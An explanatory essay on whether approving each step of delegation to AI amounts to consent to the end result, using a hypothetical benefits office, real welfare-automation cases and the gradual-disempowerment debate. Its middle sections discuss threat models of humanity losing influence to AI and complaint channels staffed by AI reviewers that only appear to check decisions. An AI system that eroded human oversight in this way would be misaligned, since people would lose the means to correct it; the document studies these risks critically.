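# Consenting to each step of delegation to AI without consenting to where the steps lead

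## Delegation, consent and end states: the question explained

People, companies and governments hand tasks and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) one at a time, and mostly by choice. For example, a firm lets a program sort its job applications, or a ministry lets one check its payments. Whoever agrees to a handover usually has the right to do so and a decent reason. Over the years, the handovers may add up to an arrangement that nobody proposed, debated or voted on. Did the people who agreed to every handover thereby agree to the arrangement? Philosophers asked much the same question about governments centuries ago.

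Much of the current interest in this question comes from a worry about gradual disempowerment, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes as people keeping nominal authority while losing effective influence. The question also applies to a single office, where it is easier to see.

### Delegation, steps and end states

Delegation here means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that previously fell to a person or institution. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), uses a narrower definition, in which delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, so that someone has to answer for the outcome. The paper classifies delegations by factors including how much freedom the system has, how closely it is watched and how far its effects can be undone (a sent email, for example, can't be called back). This report uses the wider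 definition because some of the hardest cases are those in which a system makes an office's decisions in practice while the authority and blame formally stay with an official.

A step is one act of delegation accepted by someone with the authority to accept it. A clerk who pastes claimants' files into a chatbot against office rules has delegated something but has not taken a step in this sense.

The end state is the distribution of tasks, decisions and power that exists after a series of steps. It can be good or bad, and it need not be final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names accumulated delegation as one possible route to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover is not enough to meet its definition, which applies only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. Revocability is the practical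 ability to take a delegation back, as distinct from the legal right to do so.

### A benefits office in six steps

Imagine a public office that pays unemployment and disability benefits. Over some years it hands six functions to AI.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do | Who approves it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts letters to claimants | Edit the letters and decide every claim | A team manager, because letters go out late |
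| 2 | Recommends a decision on each claim | Decide, with the recommendation in front of them | The head of claims, because similar cases get different answers |
| 3 | Decides simple claims | Decide the rest | The chief executive, under an existing legal power, because claimants wait weeks for answers nobody disputes |
| 4 | Decides all claims | Hear appeals | The legislature, because the system has made fewer errors than the staff |
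| 5 | Hears the appeals | Write the eligibility rules | The legislature again, because a backlog leaves people without money for months |
| 6 | Proposes the eligibility rules | Approve the proposals, unread | The minister, because the old rules contradict each other and earlier proposals were sound |

Nothing has to go wrong, and the office may well pay the right people faster than it ever did. But a claimant it rejects after the sixth step has no human to turn to at any point. The steps have removed the human appeal, which was part of the case for letting AI decide every claim. No one in the right-hand column approved this outcome as a whole.

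Different government offices have taken steps like these. Missouri's social services department uses AI as an administrative assistant, according to AI Magazine (2026), and caseworkers make every final eligibility decision. Michigan has gone a little further. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, November 2026) reports that a tool there looks for errors in food-benefit cases before a caseworker approves them, and that it made 17,500 checks within three months. Officials insist that the specialist remains responsible for every decision, but they have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Money is part of the motive, because a new federal law will require most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to pay some of the cost of the benefits.

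From 1 July 2026, New Zealand's benefits service, Work and Income, can automate more decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, according to its *Modernising our processes* (2026). It promises to tell clients when it has automated a decision and to have a person carry out any review. The automated systems are rule-following programs, not systems like ChatGPT, so the parallel with delegating to AI lies more in the authority delegated than in the technology. But the legal power is much wider than the announced use. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* allows the Ministry of Social Development to approve an automated system "to make any decision" under specified provisions, and repeals an earlier list of the matters such decisions could concern. It also requires the ministry's internal standard to cover accuracy, bias and human oversight,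 among other topics. The ministry's disclosure statement on the bill (2026) records that the Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

The nearest case for appeals is Nevada, where a human referee still conducts the unemployment hearing, but a Google-run tool reads the record and issues a ruling that a human referee must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool takes five minutes, plus 10 to 30 minutes for the human check, compared with anything from ten minutes to several hours without it. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the state sought such a tool because it had a large backlog and few referees. The backlog had subsided by the time of the rollout in 2026, but the state went ahead anyway.

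The sixth step is the furthest from any documented case. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations. One person who attended a demonstration for staff recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. By one employee's account, staff would still read the drafts, since their remaining job would be to "proofread this machine product".

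### What counts as consent

Consent is the act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting or exceed another's authority. Philosophers call it a normative power because it changes what people may do to one another. For example, if I consent to your use of my property, you gain a permission you did not have before (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004). In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) lists questions that philosophers dispute, including how informed, free and competent the giver must be, and which acts the permission covers (its scope).

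Acquiescence is weaker than consent. A claimant who dislikes an automated decision but lets it stand has acquiesced. Some theorists don't separate the two this way. Hurtig cites Peter Westen, who treats consent itself as a state of mind of acquiescence, a felt willingness to agree. The philosopher A. John Simmons holds that for political obligation only the act matters. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his work, a person can give the sign of consent without approving, say from embarrassment at being the lone dissenter. On that view, a manager who signs for a new tool because every other department has one has consented to it, even if half-heartedly, but someone who likes the tool and was never asked about it has not.

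It is harder to tell whether silence is consent. If the chair of a board asks for objections to a meeting date and hears none, the members have tacitly consented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons allows this only where everybody understands silence as consent, where it is clear how and when to consent, where consenting is not difficult, and where dissent would not harm the dissenter too much. It also matters who makes the proposal. If a window washer proposed the same date, the board's silence would not commit it to anything. Edward, however, uses a variant of the boardroom example in *Unintentional Consent* to argue that people can consent without even intending to.

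Claimants in Nevada do not meet Simmons's conditions even at the start. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, they may not know that AI drafted the ruling, and they cannot opt out. Refusing would mean giving up the appeal. Their position is closer to that of David Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and does not consent to the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. A known weakness of Hume's argument is that people do bind themselves to avoid terrible outcomes, for instance when they buy health insurance or surrender in a war, though those people at least perform an act of agreement.

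Later approval is also different from consent. People may come to like an arrangement they never permitted, possibly because they have lived with it. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes the appeals tool, said, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Such approval can still matter. In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song argues that a certain kind of affirmation by citizens, which Song explicitly distinguishes from consent, can give a state the right to rule them. If Song is right, contented claimants could make the six-step office legitimate from then on, though they would still never have been asked to consent to it.

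### Who consents for whom

In the benefits office, at least four parties might consent: the caseworkers who use the system, the managers who approve it, voters acting through their representatives, and the claimants.

A manager's approval is real, but the power to give it belongs to the post. *The Scope of Consent* makes this point about officials who grant building permission, whose power comes with the role and must be used within criteria set from outside. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard* names two office-holders, a "Business Owner" and a "Standard Owner", who approve each kind of automated decision. They act for the ministry, and neither can waive anything that a claimant is owed personally.

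Voters are supposed to close that gap. Collective consent is agreement given for a group by a procedure such as a vote, and it binds members who lost the vote or never noticed it. How much it can justify depends on the procedure. New Zealand's Parliament debated its bill under urgency, which meant skipping the select committee stage, where the public has its say (Crimp, *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*). The Ministry of Social Development acknowledged that it had not consulted Māori, who are over-represented among claimants, on the specific proposals. The government argued that the law would reduce delays and errors and give staff more time for people (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026). An opposition member called the law a "carte blanche expansion".

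Often nobody asks the claimants. Dina Neal, another Nevada senator, objected that the state was contracting away a citizen's rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". Outside welfare, too, people can be affected by a choice that others make for them. Ortutay, in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject AI*, reported in November 2026 that students using Google's classroom software will lose the company's search engine unless their school system opts in to AI.

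A good reply to Neal is that claimants never consented to the human caseworker either. Public offices get their authority from law, and nobody thinks a tax assessment is invalid because the taxpayer did not agree to the assessor. So the claimants' lack of consent does not by itself make the automated office illegitimate. Its legitimacy depends almost entirely on the collective decision, and on whether the people who made it knew what they were deciding.

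### Three possible answers

One answer is that legitimate steps make a legitimate result. If everyone who approved a step had the right to approve it, it is hard to say whose permission is missing. People can also consent to a procedure without consenting to each thing it produces, as *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) allows. A legislature that tells an office to keep improving itself has arguably given this kind of consent. If the whole also needed approval, many institutions that grew piece by piece and serve people well would be illegitimate.

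The opposite answer is that proper steps do not make the result legitimate. One ground for this is that the end state needs its own permission, which nobody gave. A separate ground is that nobody could give permission for some end states. John Locke held that consent cannot empower an authority to destroy or enslave its subjects, and Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) extends this idea to AI, arguing that certain decisions, such as those involving fundamental rights or coercive power, are legitimate only under human authority, and that deferring to a system one cannot second-guess is "delegation by another name". A minister who approves eligibility rules without reading them would not meet this standard, whatever the statute says.

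The remaining answer is that the steps make the result legitimate only if the people who took them had enough information, had real alternatives and could still go back. *The Axiom of Consent* observes that a record of authorisation does not show that the authorisation was informed, uncoerced or revocable, and that a delegation is not still authorised just because it persists. Parts of the law already work this way. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that in the United States, Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. In Britain, a 1998 statute permits computers to make benefit decisions but presumes human responsibility for them, and the legal magazine *Counsel* warns that too little human oversight may amount to unlawful delegation.

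The trouble with conditions such as revocability is that they can be met to different degrees. In the imagined office, the legislature can repeal the automation at any time, but it might not then be able to find people who know how to decide a disability claim. Such an office could pass a mild test of revocability and fail a strict one.

Evidence helps with some parts of this question more than others. Philosophical argument and formal models can show what follows from given premises, including whether permission for each part extends to the whole. Experiments can test whether people accept in small stages what they would refuse outright, and historical cases can show whether anyone who gave up power by small concessions got it back. Records of AI use show how delegation grows and whether people keep checking. Surveys measure what people accept, both in individual uses and overall, and the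 history of entrenched rules and expiry dates indicates which limits hold under pressure. No experiment or survey can settle the moral question alone. Even if nine in ten claimants told a pollster they were happy with the six-step office, someone would still have to argue that their present satisfaction can substitute for permission at the time.

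## How people could lose influence to AI without anyone choosing it

In the imagined benefits office, one organisation ended up with an arrangement nobody had approved. Some researchers think the same could happen to a whole society. Their argument is mostly about how people could end up with little influence through many sensible handovers to AI, even though nobody wanted that result.

### Drift into dependence

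A well-known early version of this idea appeared in Wired magazine, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and not opposed to technology, quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the passage, people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept their decisions. This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. At first, people would let machines decide more because the results were better. Later, the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then nobody could switch the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

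Joy turned the page and discovered that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. In Kaczynski's story, people choose freely early on but gradually lose that choice as they become dependent on the machines, so there is never a moment of surrender that anyone could refuse. The passage also describes an alternative in which humans keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite exercises it, since nobody needs the labour of the rest.

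Joy took these worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, but was not reassured when Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) tied a similar worry to modern machine learning, which is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety, and a system that reduces reports may not make anyone safer. Christiano argued that as more of society runs on such imperfect measures, people could slowly lose the ability to steer it towards what they care about.

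### From needing people to not needing them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version of the argument, in six claims. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the argument to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

The first claim is that economies, governments and other large systems respond to what people do and broadly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems "fairly aligned" with people. Anyone can observe that the systems respond, but whether they give people what they want is a judgement about the average. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the same systems have seized property, revoked rights and produced genocide.

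The second claim is that people keep these systems aligned in two ways. They influence them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to limit how badly it treats them. In the benefits office, caseworkers could strike or quietly decline to apply a cruel rule, but once AI decides every claim, there are no caseworkers left to do so.

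Explicit influence is easy to observe. Implicit influence is harder to observe because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The nearest comparison may be with states that get most of their income from oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little reason to look after their people, and that governments funded by taxes on AI would be in the same position. But it also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide their citizens with public jobs and services while giving them little say over who rules. The comparison therefore supports a narrower point, that a state can keep people comfortable without giving them much influence. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, gives its citizens both comfort and influence,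 so the source of a state's income doesn't by itself determine how much influence its citizens have.

The central conjecture is that both kinds of influence will weaken if these systems rely less on human labour and thought. This is close to true by definition for implicit influence, but the claim about explicit influence needs a further argument, because people who earn no wages can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented, and that AI could give that state unprecedented influence over what citizens think.

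All this assumes that AI will replace people in most roles. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts that today's AI agents are reliable enough for a takeover, but expects the gap to close, largely because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do. Waymo's driverless cars, for instance, started out in restricted parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. An office could similarly standardise its forms and remove anything that calls for discretion. It would then have less use for human judgement, even if someone later wanted to bring that judgement back.

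The fourth claim is that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI would be better than people at earning those rewards. A company that profits from an app its users regret opening would profit more if AI made the app more absorbing. Such incentives plainly exist, but it is unclear how much AI will strengthen them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, also raises the possibility that teams of humans and AI outcompete humans working alone even when the teams' output reflects human values less well.

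Fifth, trouble in one system worsens trouble in the others. Money buys political influence, laws shape markets, and culture affects what voters and customers want. The paper uses this to explain why people might not simply notice the problem and stop it. Voters might try to protect their economic position through the state, but companies that gain from replacing workers would have a motive to lobby against them and a growing budget for it.

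The individual links are familiar, but the downward spiral they would form is conjecture, and writers disagree about where it would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) says it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political discourse and shifted elections, but it supports this sweeping claim with a single citation from 2014.

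The last claim is that people would end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live comfortably and even be richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably secure basic needs such as food. Relative disempowerment has partial precedents, such as citizens who live comfortably but cannot vote. Absolute disempowerment is the most speculative part of the argument, since it requires that institutions stop serving people's needs and that nobody who still has power is willing or able to correct them.

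In this account, people can lose influence to AI without anyone lying or making threats. A manager who adopts AI because competitors have done so may be under pressure, but has still made a choice. But the manager hasn't chosen the combined effect of thousands of other managers doing the same.

### The point of no return

The drift would be much less worrying if people could undo the handovers whenever they liked. Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Before that threshold, an institution can rebuild its human expertise by normal means, such as hiring and training. After it, rebuilding costs so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution following its ordinary incentives would pay.

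Sahoo also offers a formula. Let C be an institution's capacity to question and change what the AI recommends, and D the share of decisions it delegates. Then each year:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Here U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused, and 0 otherwise. An office that delegates half its decisions but keeps its experts busy loses 4 percent of its capacity a year, or about half in 17 years. If it delegates everything and leaves its experts idle, it loses half in under four years. In Sahoo's main simulation, institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With other settings, they cross it after 8 to 50 years.

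Sahoo takes these rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and the fading of unused skills, not from measurements of institutions delegating to AI. A worse problem is that nothing in the formula lets capacity rise, so an institution that keeps delegating has to decline, however well it trains its staff. The formula all but guarantees a threshold, though Sahoo treats its appearance under every setting as a sign that the result is robust. The paper's one historical check uses American federal spending on prevention, which has nothing to do with AI, and its figures can't be right, because spending of $150 billion in 2007 was nowhere near 86 percent of a federal budget that ran to trillions. Nobody yet knows whether real institutions have such a threshold or where it lies.

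Actual cases suggest that undoing a delegation can be much harder than making it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) examines MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused roughly 40,000 benefit recipients of fraud. It began in 2013 with one administrative decision. The remedy took a court settlement and new legislation in 2017, a state Supreme Court ruling in 2022 and a $20 million settlement in 2024. Michigan did reverse the decision, and stopping the accusations took less time than these dates suggest, because part of that time went on compensation.

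Sometimes a change weakens the alternatives people could have gone back to. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Google redesigned Chrome's extension system in a way that removed what community-made filter lists needed. The lists still exist, but Chrome can't run them in full. Something similar happened when email providers began to filter spam using private data about user behaviour, which left shared public blocklists without the signals they depended on. Both changes resulted from routine decisions, with no visible political act. Someone who needs disability benefits can't switch to another state agency the way a dissatisfied Chrome user can switch browsers.

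Sahoo argues that a complaints procedure, which should help people notice mistakes before they become too hard to reverse, can also keep people from noticing them. In what he calls "legitimacy laundering", an institution opens a formal channel for objections, and the public sees that it logs and reviews them. People therefore trust the institution and accept further delegation, without noticing that the reviewers are themselves AI systems and that hardly any objection succeeds.

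Sahoo has no data on how often this happens, though an outsider could check by counting how many complaints change a decision and finding out who reviews them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that a channel for complaints adds legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical", with an impartial reviewer, a deadline and a remedy. An AI that hears appeals against another AI might meet the deadline but not be impartial or provide a remedy. Officials should also consider that few complaints may mean either that claimants are content or that they have learned that complaining is useless.

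### Would people really go quietly?

Hardly anyone in this account has fought back so far, which Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, regards as a basic flaw. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it, and that they treat the public as onlookers. People have organised against disruptive technology or against what it did to their lives. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

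Jedlička sees reasons to expect more of this. AI threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Differences between political systems, such as the European Union's regulation, the Communist Party's control in China and America's lighter rules, make a single worldwide loss of influence to AI unlikely. Jedlička also expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

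This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would end in disempowerment, because resistance can fail. The loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. That is also conjecture, though uprisings have sometimes succeeded because soldiers refused to fire, and an automated force might not refuse.

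Legal opposition has had some success, but slowly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a case in which people in Idaho challenged an algorithm that had cut their benefits. The state claimed that the algorithm was a trade secret, so they argued instead that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute, the state still had not fully put it in place. Pushback like this depends on courts that can make a government obey, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that human influence over such institutions would weaken.

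Conflict would also affect whether people could be said to have consented. If people drift quietly into an arrangement, someone can at least claim that they accepted it, but people who went on strike against it and lost plainly did not accept it.

### Ownership, taxes and obedient AI

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in a forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson grants that people might earn no wages but points out that some of them would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems aren't paid, all the income goes to human owners. If they are paid, competition between systems that anyone can copy might push their wages down to the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give it to people. People with money would still decide what culture gets made, because they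 would be buying it.

Kulveit answered that property and taxes both rely on a state to enforce them, so people would depend more on the state. Davidson replied that property already relies on the state completely. A co-author of Kulveit's then pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Ownership is therefore a less reliable protection than wages, though it still has some value. On culture, Kulveit objected that people's tastes are not fixed, and that whoever produces most of the culture helps shape what people want to buy.

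The two also disagree about how much it would help if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what people intend. Davidson doubts that the handful of people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, while the people nominally in charge sign what it produces. His example is the British tax authority, which collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. The example shows that people can keep a formal position after losing the power that came with it, though it is an imperfect fit because English kings lost their power partly through a civil war, an execution and a deposition.

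One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders who saw this coming would still not change the AI's goals. They would knowingly take a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left AI unconstrained afterwards, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same. Davidson considers such outcomes possible but guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Neither side has data that would settle this, and Davidson describes his whole post as "very rough".

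Davidson concedes that the process could well concentrate power among a relatively small number of owners, executives and officials, which is close to the alternative in Kaczynski's passage. This concession matters more for consent than the part in dispute, because most people would lose control even if humanity as a whole kept it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that such a score doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A world run by a few dozen people might score quite well, although everyone else would have lost their influence without agreeing to it.

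### A peaceful loss of power

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, agrees that humans will probably lose relative power, even under strict regulation, but says this doesn't have to be bad if it happens peacefully.

Barnett compares humanity to the European aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but many did well individually in the new economy, and some became industrialists. Most other people gained, and few now wish that the aristocracy had kept its influence. Barnett argues that people could similarly live off their property, as retirees do, with the law to protect them. If AI systems turn out to have interests that deserve moral weight, their rise would be no sadder than children growing up and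 taking over from their parents.

The comparison with the aristocracy's decline is imperfect. It is still an open question whether AI systems have interests, as the commoners who gained from that decline undoubtedly did. A ruined aristocrat could also get a job, which may not be possible for someone whose work no longer has any value. Barnett argues for relying on the law because it already protects individuals, even though each is far weaker than the rest of society combined. One critic asked in response whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett is right about individuals, but the people who uphold the law today also need its protection, and a much more powerful AI might not.

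Even if Barnett is right about all of this, it would show only that the outcome is good, not that anyone agreed to it. A surgeon who operates without permission and cures the patient has still operated without permission. People can also knowingly consent to something that turns out badly. Aristocrats have lost power both with and without their consent. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles in the French National Assembly renounced their feudal privileges, and thousands of nobles who were not in the room lost theirs without being asked.

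## Whether permission for each step is permission for the result

The nobles in the Assembly could certainly give up their own privileges, but it is less clear what right they had to give up other people's. Suppose that, in some other series of handovers, everyone gives up only what belongs to them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that the result could not then be unjust, because "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just" (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). If he is right, the end state doesn't need anyone's consent, as long as the starting point was fair and nobody wronged anybody on the way.

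### Fair steps from a fair start

In Nozick's best-known example, a society starts with whatever distribution of wealth you consider perfectly fair. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain agrees to play for a team on condition that everyone who comes to a home game drops 25 cents into a box for him. By the end of the season, a million payments have given him an extra $250,000, and the distribution is no longer the one you chose. But the fans had a right to their money, and they wanted to see him play. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, defend the example and point out that Nozick compares just transfers to valid inferences in logic. A valid argument from true premises never reaches a false conclusion, however many steps it has, and in Nozick's view the same is true of just transfers, which never turn a just distribution into an unjust one.

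Anyone who objects to the result therefore has to explain how a million harmless payments made a fair society unfair. Critics of delegation to AI face the same challenge. If a million people each replace their accountant with a program, they are within their rights, since no accountant is entitled to their business. A few software companies may end up doing nearly everyone's accounts as a result. To prevent this, someone would have to forbid the next customer from doing what earlier customers were free to do.

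Nozick accepted outcomes much worse than a basketball player becoming rich. Later in the book he imagines people who raise money by selling shares in themselves, such as the right to decide what job they try for, what they wear or which books they read. One buyer, or a small group, ends up with all the rights that some sellers put up for sale, and so controls much of their lives. Because this domination came about through voluntary exchanges, Nozick calls it "not unjust", though he adds that some people find it intolerable. So even if his principle is true, it doesn't guarantee that the result of voluntary steps is worth living in.

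### What the fans did not agree to

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, thought the fans had agreed to less than Nozick supposed. His *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995) defends socialism against the example, but people who are not socialists can accept his objections too. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, quotes the main ones.

According to Cohen, Nozick assumes that a fan who will pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play is also willing for Chamberlain to have the money. But the fans might care about living among equals and worry about the power a very rich man would have over them. Some would gladly miss the games if enough other people did the same, but staying home alone achieves nothing, so they buy a ticket. Cohen suggests that they could vote for a tax that limits differences in wealth, and then enjoy the basketball without helping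 to create a ruling class. A manager who adopts AI because competitors have adopted it is in much the same position. The purchase shows that the manager would rather have the tool than be the only one without it, but the manager may still wish that nobody had it.

Cohen's other objection concerns people who never bought a ticket. Nozick says their shares have not changed. Cohen replies that what people can do with their share depends on what everybody else has, so people outside the deal, including those not yet born, can have a legitimate interest in stopping it. Someone who wants to keep a human accountant still has every right to hire one after a million others have switched to AI, but that right is worth less if few accountants are left and they charge far more.

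In the next chapter of his book, *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, Cohen complains that Nozick is so sure of the principle that he applies it without arguing for it. Another objection is to the starting point. Sanchez (2011) notes that a fair distribution might entitle everyone, including each new child, to a share of what society produces over time, instead of to a fixed set of possessions. In that case, today's holders can't trade all of it away, because some of it will belong to people not yet born.

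Nozick's defenders have a good answer to part of this. The philosopher Gordon Barnes argued that many harmless exchanges could together produce extreme inequality and harm people who took no part in them. Rodgers and Rodgers reply that Nozick never ignored such effects. His theory includes a proviso, adapted from Locke, that people may not acquire things in a way that makes others worse off. He applies it to trades as well, so nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world. If a series of trades has the effect of a forbidden acquisition, the series breaks the rule. This keeps the principle true, but it means nobody can tell whether a step is just by examining that step alone. An official who approves a handover would also need to know what the other handovers add up to.

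Rodgers and Rodgers also describe a stricter rule proposed by Eric Mack, another libertarian. Under Mack's rule, people may not use their property in ways that severely nullify someone else's ability to act on the world with their own talents and energies, even if they never touch that person. Mack thinks a market normally gives people plenty of ways to use their talents and energies, but that might change if AI made human work nearly worthless. A libertarian who accepted Mack's rule could then object to the end state, even if nobody had stolen anything or broken a contract. Beating a competitor clearly isn't enough to break the rule, but how much people would have to lose is open to argument.

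Future generations are a problem for the principle even in Nozick's own story. The people who sold shares in themselves keep trading until everyone owns exactly one share in everybody, and a single meeting decides everything for all of them. Some of their children then refuse to sign up. Board members claim that the children consented by growing up under the system, but everyone else realises that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". The children may leave for Mars, but no settlement there has survived for more than six months. Essential Scholars (2023) reads the story as proof that collective decision-making always violates rights, but a narrower conclusion is enough here. If parents can't consent for their adult children even in a story where every parent signed, then the voluntary choices of today's companies and governments can't amount to the consent of people born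 after them.

### Changes that leave the main thing alone

*The Tale of the Slave* comes straight after this story. In it, Nozick asks the reader to imagine being a slave through nine cases. At first the master is brutal. Then he beats his slaves only for breaking stated rules, shares things out according to need and merit, and asks for three days' work a week instead of seven. Later he lets them take jobs in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. In the sixth case, he hands his power over you to his 10,000 slaves, who vote on what to do with your earnings and which activities to forbid you. You may then join their discussions. Next, they count your vote only to break an exact tie, which has never happened. Finally, they count your vote along with theirs. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

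Robert Nozick evidently wanted readers of his "Tale of the Slave" to answer that no step ended the slavery. Roderick Long, in *A Heap of Slavery* (AAE Blog, 2008), argues that the tale is better than the trick of adding pebbles one at a time and denying that they ever make a heap. Each pebble does make the pile a little more like a heap, whereas Long says the slave is treated more kindly at each stage without becoming any freer.

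That is too strong. A slave who can choose where to work is freer than one whose master calls him out in the middle of the night. The last case also differs from the others in a way Nozick plays down. Your vote matters only if the rest are tied, but the same is true of everyone else's, and the decisions bind the other voters as well as you. A person with one vote among equals has very little power but doesn't obviously have a master.

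The tale still shows how easy it is to watch the wrong thing. Claimants in the imagined benefits office get clearer letters, then more consistent decisions, then faster ones. If they judge each step by how the office treats them, they may approve of all six steps and overlook that nobody asked them at any stage. The eighth case, with its ballot that nobody has ever needed to open, is also uncomfortably close to that of the minister who signs the new eligibility rules unread, because in both cases someone has a formal say that has never changed anything.

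### How far a permission reaches

Someone could reject Nozick's principle, which is about justice, and still think that people who approved every step had consented to the result. Whether they had depends on how much a permission covers. The encyclopedia entry *The Scope of Consent* separates what people agree to from what they permit. A patient who lets a nurse take blood permits the nurse to use a syringe made in Scotland, even if the patient doesn't know where it was made and so never agreed to a Scottish one. All consent involves ignorance of countless facts. Regret doesn't cancel consent either. Someone who has a casual affair may wish it had never happened once the other person won't leave them alone, but they did consent to it.

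Broad permission still has limits. People who donate samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research, can permit studies that nobody has thought of yet, but this does not permit the biobank to sell their data or give it to the police. Permission can also lapse over time. If someone agrees to a kiss but the other person leaves and comes back twenty years later, the earlier yes no longer counts. Similarly, a manager who approved a program for drafting letters has probably approved next month's update, but not a successor ten years later that shares only its name.

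Tom Dougherty offers a three-part test for such cases in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, which Ichikawa (2022) quotes in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. First, the person must have consented and not revoked the consent. Second, the evidence available to the one who wants to act must sufficiently support the view that the person meant to permit this act. Third, the evidence must still support that view after the checks that due care requires. A doctor whose patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, for example, has to find out whether the patient understood.

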